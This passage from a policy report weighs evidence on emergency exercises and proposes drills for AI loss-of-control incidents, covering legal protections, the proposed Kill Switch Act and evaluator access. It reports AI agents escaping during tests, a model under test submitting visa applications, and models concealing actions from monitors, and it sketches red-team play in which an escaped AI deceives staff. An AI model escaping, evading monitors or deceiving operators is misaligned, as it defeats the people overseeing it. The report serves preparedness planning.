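Skills can also fade quickly. Masoumian Hosseini and colleagues trained 60 Iranian nursing students in two ways. Those who studied cases performed significantly worse after a month than after a week. Those who practiced with a game until they were fluent retained their skills better, although their decline narrowly missed statistical significance.

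Mirzaei and colleagues found that nurses who attended lectures and a two-hour tabletop exercise scored higher a month later than nurses who attended only the lectures. However, the first group had also received two more hours of training.

Clinical skills may fade at a different rate from a cabinet secretary's knowledge of who can order a shutdown. Longer studies are also scarce. Of the 13 studies that Prashanth and colleagues reviewed, only one retested participants later, after a week. In Manchester, one participant panicked briefly and then "fell into training mode", but could not say whether the training would have worked as well six months later.

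The schedules of existing programs are therefore mostly a matter of judgment. For example, hospitals in England must test their communications every six months and hold a tabletop exercise every year and a live exercise every three years, but Skryabina and colleagues concluded that nobody knows the best frequency. Staff turnover is a clearer reason to repeat exercises, and it applies even if the people who stay forget nothing. If a fifth of an organization's staff leave each year, more than a third of the people who took part in an exercise will be gone after two years.

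*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský et al., 2026) came close to testing the effect of repetition. It analyzed 23 teams, mostly of students, who handled simulated cyberattacks in sessions of about 90 minutes. Teams were more likely to complete a task when their emails showed the kind of thinking it required, such as investigating a problem instead of just acknowledging it. But this explained only about 4 percent of the variation in success.

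A statistical model that used the text of the emails and records of the teams' actions did better. Given one completed task and one failed task, it would pick out the completed one about 80 percent of the time. The study measures success in an exercise, so it can't show which teams would do well in a real attack.

Thirteen of the teams took part in a series of four exercises over several weeks, but Borchers and colleagues do not report whether those teams improved. Someone else could check using the published data, though it would be hard to separate improvement from differences in difficulty between the exercises.

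### Can exercises do harm?

Exercises could make people overconfident, but there is little direct evidence on how often this happens. In Manchester, health workers who had exercised felt better trained but did not rate the response any higher. Overconfidence could explain this, but so could the help they gave their colleagues. Managers may also be reassured by the number of exercises completed. After its 100 exercises, Greater Manchester Police admitted that it had "failed to plan effectively."

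Another risk is depending on a few well-practiced people. Skryabina and colleagues found that Manchester's hospitals relied too heavily on experienced staff who had recently taken part in exercises. Such a hospital could be much less prepared when those people are away.

Staff can also rehearse the wrong response. Manchester's ambulance service did not allow non-specialist crews into a "warm zone," an area where attackers might still be a threat. Armed police had quickly secured the room where the bomb exploded, but medical help was kept out because the room was believed to be a warm zone. The rule came from policy, not an exercise, but exercises that treat such a rule as the right answer could make people less willing to question it. This risk is probably greater for AI, because nobody has yet dealt with a large loss of control and planners can't be sure which responses would work.

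Large exercises are also expensive, as TOPOFF 3 showed, and people may learn nearly as much from smaller ones. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, found that hospital staff get many of the same learning benefits from simple simulations as from full-scale exercises. The Socrates exercise used ETS, which represents patients with magnetic figures on a board. This system can't reveal problems such as incompatible radios.

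### How strong is the evidence?

| Claim | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises improve knowledge and confidence in the short term | Strong | Many studies agree, though mostly of health workers |
| Exercises find gaps in plans | Moderate | Organizations often report this, but some participants disagree |
| Practicing a plan shortly before an emergency improves the response | Weak but encouraging | Detailed accounts from Manchester's hospitals |
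| Organizations that exercise more respond better | Very weak | No good comparison, and Greater Manchester Police is a counterexample |
| Skills last until the next exercise | Unknown | Researchers rarely test people after more than a month |

Researchers could run a better study without waiting for a disaster. They could recruit about 200 hospitals and randomly assign half to hold one extra exercise over two years and the other half to hold three. Evaluators who did not know which group a hospital was in would then run unannounced drills with a new scenario and time the response. Repeating the drills after six and 18 months would show how fast skills fade. Researchers could also compare the groups' response times in ordinary emergencies that happen often enough, such as bus crashes and power failures.

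If 50 percent of hospitals with one extra exercise met a time limit, compared with 70 percent of those with three, a study would need about 93 hospitals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

There are far too few frontier developers for a trial like this. A large developer could instead randomly assign some of its on-call teams to extra drills and compare how long each team took to go from alarm to pause. But the teams would talk to one another, which would make the comparison less clear, as happened in Manchester's hospitals.

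## How can AI companies take part without giving up their secrets?

A developer can drill its own staff in private, but in an exercise with governments and other companies, it has to reveal something about how it would respond. Much of what planners need, such as how long it takes to stop a training run, is less sensitive than it sounds. American law offers several protections for more sensitive information, but they all have large gaps. It is probably better to design exercises so that few people see the secrets, and to let an independent evaluator say whether the secrets changed the findings.

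### What planners would ask for

To write a realistic scenario, planners would want four kinds of information from a developer.

| Information | Use in an exercise | Why a company might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of its monitoring | Planners can choose an escape that staff would plausibly miss at first | An attacker could exploit the same gap |
| Shutdown procedure | Players learn who has to agree and how long it takes | An outsider could learn how to trigger a shutdown or obstruct one |
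| Where its models run | Players know which data centers to check | Thieves and saboteurs would like the same list, and rivals could estimate the company's computing power |
| Emergency contacts | Players can call the people who would really answer | Hackers could impersonate those people |

The limits of monitoring are also sensitive because developers train models on enormous amounts of text, so a published account of what the monitors miss could end up in the training data of a model they are supposed to watch. Power companies don't face this problem with the GridEx report, because their equipment doesn't learn from text.

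Planners can often ask companies for a result instead of a method. For example, they may need to know that a certain kind of activity would go unnoticed for six hours, but they rarely need to know which software would fail to detect it.

Results can still be embarrassing, and they create legal risk. A company that learns in an exercise that it needs nine hours to stop a training run has a written record that it knew about the problem. After a real accident, the victims' lawyers would ask for that record, and a regulator might too.

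Companies have been slow to disclose even real incidents. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, reported that OpenAI and other developers often revealed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers predicted that voluntary sharing with the government would probably not be enough as companies had more to lose from transparency. They recommended regular tabletop exercises with the private sector and a plan for making companies share information if voluntary methods failed.

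### What companies complained about in TOPOFF

Companies' main complaint about TOPOFF 3 was that the government told them too little. The exercise involved 156 private organizations, and some of their representatives worked from the federal center that communicates with infrastructure companies in a crisis. They concluded that information came slowly and was "of insufficient quantity", the DHS Office of Inspector General reported. During the planning, some could not tell which of two federal centers to contact. The organizers also did not consult companies enough early on, so planners were unsure which industries would take part.

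Secrecy was also a problem, though there is less evidence for it. Many companies shared information through trade associations and informal networks, and the Inspector General warned that companies could share less if they feared someone would misuse their commercial secrets. The Inspector General's discussion of the private sector gives no example of a company refusing to reveal information.

Smaller businesses faced other obstacles. The FBI's information-sharing network was free but required a records check, which could put off people worried about their privacy. The financial industry's center offered free basic membership but charged up to $50,000 a year for higher tiers. An escaped AI agent could easily end up on the servers of a small hosting company that would not pay such a fee.

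Companies also took part in TOPOFF 4, in 2007. TOPOFF 3 suggests that AI developers will want something in return for their information. For example, officials could tell them during the exercise whether intelligence agencies suspected a foreign government, since that might change how a company's security team responds.

### What the law protects

A company that shares information for an exercise could rely on several protections, none of which covers everything.

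| Protection | What it does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Exempts security information that companies voluntarily give DHS from public-records laws, and limits its use in civil lawsuits | Information that DHS compels, and copies that others obtain from the company itself |
| Exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act | Let federal agencies refuse public requests for trade secrets and confidential business information | Court orders and demands from Congress |
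| Traffic Light Protocol | Labels information by how widely recipients may share it, from red (only the people who received it) to clear (anyone) | It has no legal force |
| Non-disclosure agreements | Let a company sue someone who signed and then leaked | People who did not sign, and some disclosures that the law requires or protects |
| Security clearances | Let vetted people see classified information | Company secrets that the government has not classified |

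The 2002 act is probably the strongest of these, but it protects only information that companies submit voluntarily. If Congress let DHS compel AI companies to submit their shutdown plans for an exercise, the act would no longer cover those plans. A compulsory exercise program would therefore need its own protection for what companies reveal.

The act also covers only information about the security of critical infrastructure. A list of data centers might well qualify, but it is less clear whether information about monitoring an experimental model would.

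It also does not protect the company's own copy of an exercise report, which a plaintiff could still demand in court. Companies can ask their lawyers to direct the review so that it might count as privileged legal advice. But lawyers protect that privilege by limiting who reads the report, and the engineers who have to fix the problem need to read it.

Clearances are useful mainly when the government wants to share its own secrets with a company. An official could tell a cleared executive that a hostile state may be behind an attack, but the executive could not pass this on to the uncleared engineer checking the logs. Exercise planners could test this by giving one executive classified information as part of the scenario and seeing whether the company can act on it.

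### An information-sharing law about to expire

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical details of cyberattacks with one another or with the government. If OpenAI had recognized its agents' activity sooner, it could have sent Hugging Face details of the break-in under the law's protections. But the law covers signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, and a list of who can order a shutdown would not obviously qualify.

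The law has already lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A temporary measure keeps it in force until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law's liability protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). However, Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A company planning an exercise for next year therefore can't count on the law being in force.

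The forum where companies and officials met in private has also been unstable. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let them discuss security without following the usual federal rules on open meetings. DHS abolished it in March 2025. Smart Cities Dive reported that some industries then stopped discussing certain sensitive subjects with the government.

DHS announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, at the end of June 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive, it has an initial term of two years, which DHS can renew, but lacks the liability protections that companies had under the old council. The CyberScoop commentary *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, by a former CISA employee, explains that the new councils can also meet in private, but the Freedom of Information Act still applies to their records. It suggests AI threats as a possible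 subject for one of the new councils that span several industries. Such a council could plan an exercise in private, though companies would need to be careful about what they put in writing.

It is also unclear which part of the government AI companies should talk to. CISA runs ANCHOR-CI, but President Trump assigned a new White House task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that CISA had been absent from public discussions of the task force. The 2002 act protects information that companies submit to DHS, so information that a developer gave only to the task force might not be protected.

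That month, the task force discussed letting infrastructure operators report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to Constantin. It also discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The administration described the legal protection as being for operators, so developers might get a new duty to report without similar protection.

### Can rivals rehearse together?

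US antitrust law bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain competition. Practicing how to warn one another about an escaped agent would be hard to describe as such an agreement. The legal risk grows if participants reveal when they will release their next models, or agree to all stop training after an accident.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

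The suit is about public statements, and its allegations are unproven. But it will make company lawyers nervous about any exercise in which rivals meet and decide to pause.

In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better choice for exercises. An exemption would probably need an act of Congress, and a broad exemption could shelter collusion. Regulators could issue guidance sooner, and it could list the subjects that companies can safely discuss. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent by saying that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

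Guidance would not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers', however. The 2015 information-sharing law contains an antitrust exemption for companies that help one another against cyber threats, but the exemption will end if the law lapses.

Organizers can also reduce the risk by separating the companies for sensitive decisions. The companies could practice warning one another in the same room, then go to separate rooms to decide whether to pause training, with each telling only the controllers its decision. This would make the exercise somewhat less realistic, since executives in a real crisis might well want to know what their rivals were doing.

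### What Anthropic showed an outside evaluator

Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read material that the public can't see. By October 2025, METR had received redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a section on whether AI could dangerously speed up AI research, and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public versions of both reports, which suggests that an outsider with access can influence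 what a company publishes.

The withheld material mattered most in METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which tentatively agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An exercise planner who had only the public report might therefore have written a scenario in which the monitoring was unrealistically strong.

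In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This may be a sincere safety concern, but a company protecting its lead would give the same reason, and readers can't tell which motive mattered more.

These reviews show that a developer can let outsiders see sensitive material without publishing it, but they are weaker evidence that this would work for an exercise. METR read documents and questioned a company that had invited it, while an exercise would involve many more people, some from rival companies. Reading documents also doesn't show how staff would respond to an alarm at night.

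### Designing around the secrets

A trusted planner inside each company could adapt a common outline, as in GridEx. If the outline called for an AI agent to escape unnoticed, the planner could pick a real gap in the company's security without telling anyone outside. This would keep the scenario realistic, but the planner could choose an easy gap to spare colleagues. An evaluator like METR could read the planner's version beforehand under a non-disclosure agreement and check that it is hard enough.

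Organizers could instead invent a company, as RAND Europe did with FlowGPT in its exercises for European officials. A fictional developer could combine one company's slow alarms with another's confusing chain of command, so neither company would have to admit to its flaw. This would work well for teaching officials what to ask a developer, and it avoids most of the legal problems. But an exercise with a fictional company can't reveal that a real company's emergency number is out of date, and no real company would have to correct anything afterward.

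Companies could also play the same scenario separately and give their results to a neutral organization. Suppose six developers took 20, 35, 40, 55, 90 and 540 minutes to go from alarm to pause. The average, 130 minutes, is a poor guide to any company's time, and the median, about 48 minutes, doesn't show that one company took nine hours. With so few developers, publishing the slowest time could reveal which company it was. The organization could instead report that four of the six met a one-hour target, which is useful and reveals fairly little about any one company, and give the named results to a regulator.

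However, separate exercises can't test whether companies warn one another, which was a large part of what went wrong between OpenAI and Hugging Face. Warnings require sharing few secrets, so companies could drill their shutdowns separately and practice their warning calls together.

Whichever design they choose, organizers could write two versions of the report. The full version would go to the companies and to officials who can require corrections, and the public would get a shorter one. METR tried something similar in an early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, writing a private report for each company and one public report. METR said the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

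Withholding evidence from the public weakens accountability, because the public has to trust people who have seen more. A short statement about what is missing can reduce this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. An exercise evaluator could make the same kind of statement. If the evaluator could not honestly do so, the public report should say whether leaving out the evidence made the companies look better or worse prepared.

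## What would an AI program require that these models lack?

No American agency has both a duty to rehearse AI emergencies and the power to make developers take part, so even if companies agreed on how to protect their secrets, they could still have no exercise to attend. An AI program would also have to run far more often than FEMA's national exercises, because a scenario could be out of date before anyone played it, and its planners would have to simulate an opponent that reacts to the players. Much of this could begin under existing law, but any company could decline to join.

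### What researchers have proposed

Several research groups have recommended exercises, usually in a sentence or two. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to write clear procedures for escalating an alarm and to test them in regular exercises. It also warns that nobody has set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Officials in RAND Europe's sessions ran into this problem and spent time debating whether they had a national crisis. Exercises could help set the thresholds. For example, organizers could give several groups the same evidence and record the point at which each would declare an emergency.

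Egan and colleagues, at the Center for a New American Security, recommend joint tabletop exercises that include nonprofits. They also want a formal way to review incidents, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, about responding to AI incidents in real time. In their summary, Stix and colleagues call for emergency response plans that are wide-reaching and easy to enact, but don't mention exercises to test them.

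RAND's advice and the Center's would complement each other, because developers' own drills would test only whether a company can stop a model, while joint tabletops would test only whether it would call the government. In their summaries, neither group specifies how often to hold exercises or who should follow up on the findings.

### Who would own the program?

Four parts of the US government could plausibly run it.

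| Candidate | What it would bring | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA | A legal duty to hold national exercises, and staff who design them | Expertise in AI, and power over companies |
| CISA | Cyber Storm, and AI tabletops with developers in 2024 | Power to make developers attend, and a clear role in the White House's AI work |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Technical experts who evaluate AI models | A large exercise program, and power over companies |
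| White House AI task force | Access to chief executives and to intelligence | Permanence |

President Trump chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, whose subjects include "model control and accountability."

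The task force has already dealt with a small incident, in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The incident prompted the task force's first "action." The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It can probably convene six chief executives faster than FEMA could. But its 120 days end in mid-February 2027, and a standing program needs an owner that will still exist for the retest.

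Responsibility for responding to an AI crisis is becoming more divided. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models." The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from June, would send developers' incident reports to the Commerce Department, while the AI Kill Switch Act would send them to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the first bill and co-sponsors the second. If both passed, one agency might know what a model could do, another might hold the first report of its escape, and a third might have the power to shut it down.

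CISA is probably the best owner of the four. It already holds exercises with companies, and under the Kill Switch Act its director would carry out shutdown orders. CAISI could write the technical parts of the scenario, since Egan and colleagues want it to lead the government's work on AI risks. FEMA could handle the power cuts and closed hospitals. But CISA would then be rehearsing orders that its own director would carry out, so someone else should judge the results.

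### What the Kill Switch Act would allow

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the government its first specific power to order an AI system shut down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

DHS could act after any of four kinds of incident:

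- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario." One example is a system that gets access to its own weights without permission.

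The last of these is much broader than the International AI Safety Report's definition and would include many events that Stix and colleagues would call deviations. An agent that misunderstood its instructions and deleted the wrong files might qualify. Any order must be proportionate to the incident, so DHS would not have to respond to a minor error with a shutdown, but officials would need practice in distinguishing minor errors from serious incidents.

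Before issuing an order, DHS would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. It could then tell the company to suspend certain accounts, cut off all users, or shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would verify compliance. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

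This would fill one gap in FEMA's list of capabilities, the lack of anyone with authority to order a shutdown, but would leave several others.

The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing," since testers deliberately provoke bad behavior and shouldn't have to report each success to the government. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment," so DHS might argue that the exclusion ends when a model escapes. The bill would be more useful if it settled whether the exclusion still applies then, because several known escapes happened during tests.

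It also applies to companies that sell access to their own systems. If a model copied itself to a small hosting company's servers, DHS could order the developer to shut it down, but the developer might be unable to reach the copy. The hosting company probably would not be covered.

The deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, far too long for the 18-hour search in the earlier example of an AI capability target. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, but not to practice doing so. DHS would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, and these could recommend drills.

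The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he can reintroduce it as a member of the new House majority's leadership.

### What companies have promised

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

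The companies agreed on dates in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
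| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying |

The accord therefore includes an evaluator and a way to follow up findings, both of which AI exercises have mostly lacked. It doesn't appear to include any exercises, and the auditors have no deadline. The companies could easily add a shutdown drill to the standards due in January. Auditors would learn more from watching the night shift try to stop a training run than from reading the procedure.

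Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, are not among the six signatories. Any serious search for escaped copies would also involve smaller cloud companies, chip owners, telephone networks and foreign hosts, and none of them are part of the accord.

State laws in California, New York and Illinois go further on reporting, but none appears to require exercises. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, as Stix and colleagues note. Reports are due within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those auditors could still ask for drill records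 as evidence that a company's plan works.

### How quickly would an exercise go out of date?

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it.

FEMA's national exercises can be two years apart. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times between exercises, so models at the second exercise could handle tasks about 100 times as long as those that models could handle at the first. The last column of the table shows what would happen if progress were half as fast.

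| Time between exercises | Doublings | Growth in task length | Growth if doubling takes 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | 6.7 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 4 years | 13.3 | 10,000 times | 100 times |

The four-year row matches the life of FEMA's list of exercise priorities.

These figures measure task length, not danger. A model that can handle tasks 100 times as long is not 100 times as likely to escape, because escape also depends on what the model is trying to do and how well its developer contains it. METR's tasks mostly involve software. Responders would also have better AI tools. The trend could slow if computing power runs short, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research, so the bottom row is not a forecast.

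Even the slower column is a problem for planners. Some parts of an exercise would go out of date much faster than others. A list of emergency contacts goes out of date when people change jobs, regardless of what the models can do. The scenario, and any time limit based on how fast an agent spreads, could be obsolete within months. An AI program could fix the dates and objectives early, as FEMA does, but it should write the scenario in the last few weeks and recheck the time limits every quarter.

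### Making it realistic

Gruetzemacher expects that certain kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people make decisions, and wants automatic circuit breakers at individual facilities and at the national and global levels. Because software would make these cutoff decisions in seconds, officials can only rehearse what comes before and after them, such as agreeing which cutoffs need no permission and who may reset them. An exercise could open at 2 a.m., just after a breaker has isolated a data center, with the owner demanding to be reconnected because a hospital's records are stored there. Organizers could also time how long it takes at that hour to complete the consultation between three senior officials that the Kill Switch Act requires.

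Players should also have to work out what is happening, instead of learning it from a briefing as they do in Robot Insurgency. A better design would give the developer an ambiguous alarm, a hosting company some strange logs, and an intelligence agency a mistaken report blaming a foreign government. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use, so the developer might also have a falsely reassuring test result. Nobody would reveal the answer until the exercise ended.

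An opponent that adapts is harder to script. HSEEP's list of events gives each message a planned time and an expected response, which suits a hurricane. For an AI adversary, organizers would need a red team that is free to change its plans. The team could try to keep one copy of the model running until the players declare the emergency over. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might deceive or persuade people, so a red team member might phone the operations center and pose as an engineer who needs a server switched back on.

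This freedom makes results harder to compare, because one year's red team may be cleverer than the next. Organizers could start every exercise with the same events on the same schedule, then let the red team choose its own moves. Using a real AI model as the opponent would be more realistic but could cause a real escape, as OpenAI's hacking test did. A human red team with a written list of permitted moves would be safer, at least at first.

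AI systems can also run in countries where a government's shutdown orders generally don't apply. The British government rejected a proposed AI "kill switch" in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a fair point about models used over the internet, but Britain might still need to shut down copies running in its own data centers. The Kill Switch Act would let DHS investigate abroad only where the law allows. Gruetzemacher thinks containing a system that has spread worldwide would take either international coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty.

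The United States could start with allies, since Britain and Canada joined TOPOFF 3 and Canadian utilities take part in GridEx. Working with China would be harder. China included AI security risks in its revised national emergency response plan in 2025, alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks, so its officials have a formal reason to prepare. But the plan doesn't show that they have rehearsed for a loss of control over AI. A joint exercise may be politically impossible for now, but the two governments could test a phone line without revealing much.

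The response might also do serious damage. Gruetzemacher points out that cutting power could endanger people on life support and losing digital infrastructure could break supply chains. He also argues that officials are more likely to authorize drastic measures if they know the harm will be manageable. Exercises should therefore include some people who would suffer from a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act suggests that companies might have to switch to an older model. In an exercise, a bank could find out whether its systems still worked after the switch and whether the older model had the same flaw. Evaluators should also count a needless shutdown as a failure, or players will learn to switch everything off.

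### What one year might look like

This schedule is an illustration, and no agency or company has proposed it.

| When | Activity | What evaluators would record |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, unannounced | Each developer stops a harmless job on its own computers | Minutes from alarm to stop |
| January | Tabletop on whether an AI system is responsible | When players declare an emergency, and on what evidence |
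| April | Tabletop on ordering a shutdown | Who gives the order, and under what law |
| July | Tabletop on copies in foreign data centers | Which governments and companies players can reach |
| October | Tabletop on restoring services safely | What players check before they lift containment |
| November | 36-hour functional exercise with a red team | Time to warn others, trace copies and isolate them |
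| December | Outside evaluator's report | An owner and due date for each correction |
| Within 90 days of the report | Retests of the corrections | Whether players now meet the target |

The monthly drill should be timed from the alarm. OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But in September the company took about two and a half hours to stop a training run after a person had reviewed the alert. If a drill lasted 50 minutes and the system needed 35 seconds of that, people would account for almost 99 percent of the delay. A faster system would hardly help, but letting the engineer on duty give the halt order might. The 35-second figure also covers only jobs that OpenAI controls, not copies that have escaped.

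The functional exercise would run through the night, unlike GridEx, which runs during office hours. Participants would include developers, cloud companies, CISA, CAISI, FEMA and at least one allied government. If players needed seven hours to reach a hosting company because its emergency number went to a sales office, the company would have to fix the number, and an evaluator would call it on a Sunday in February to check the fix.

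An evaluator from outside CISA and the companies should write the report, with a private version for the people who have to make corrections. If a developer refused to take part, the program could do little more than publicize the refusal, since there is no operating license to withhold.

### The case against a separate program

The schedule above would give each developer 17 exercise dates a year, not counting retests. The people best qualified to take part often monitor real models, so pulling them away could make an accident slightly more likely. Small companies would find the schedule even harder to meet.

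A separate program would also add to the large exercises that FEMA, CISA and the Department of Energy already run and are not required to coordinate. The AI incidents of 2026 mostly looked like break-ins, which cyber exercises already cover. Adding an escaped AI agent to the NLE 2026 scenario would cost very little. Cyber Storm could add one too, but the next Cyber Storm is not due until 2028.

Another objection is that the money would do more good elsewhere. Gruetzemacher considers making infrastructure more resilient particularly tractable, and a physical cutoff at a power plant works even if officials panic. Companies might also use exercises to argue that they need no further regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

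The objection about resilience is only partly convincing, since somebody has to decide when to use the cutoff and when to reset it. The worry about companies is a reason to have outside evaluators and publish results, whoever runs the exercises. Staff time and duplication are more serious problems, and they suggest that AI exercises should share staff, evaluators and some events with CISA's existing program, and that small companies should join only the parts that concern them.

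AI exercises would still need their own schedule. Monthly shutdown drills don't fit into an exercise held every two years, and no existing program practices tracing copies of a model. CISA could try the schedule for a year with the companies that signed the accord. If nearly all the findings were ordinary cybersecurity problems, it could fold the exercises back into Cyber Storm.
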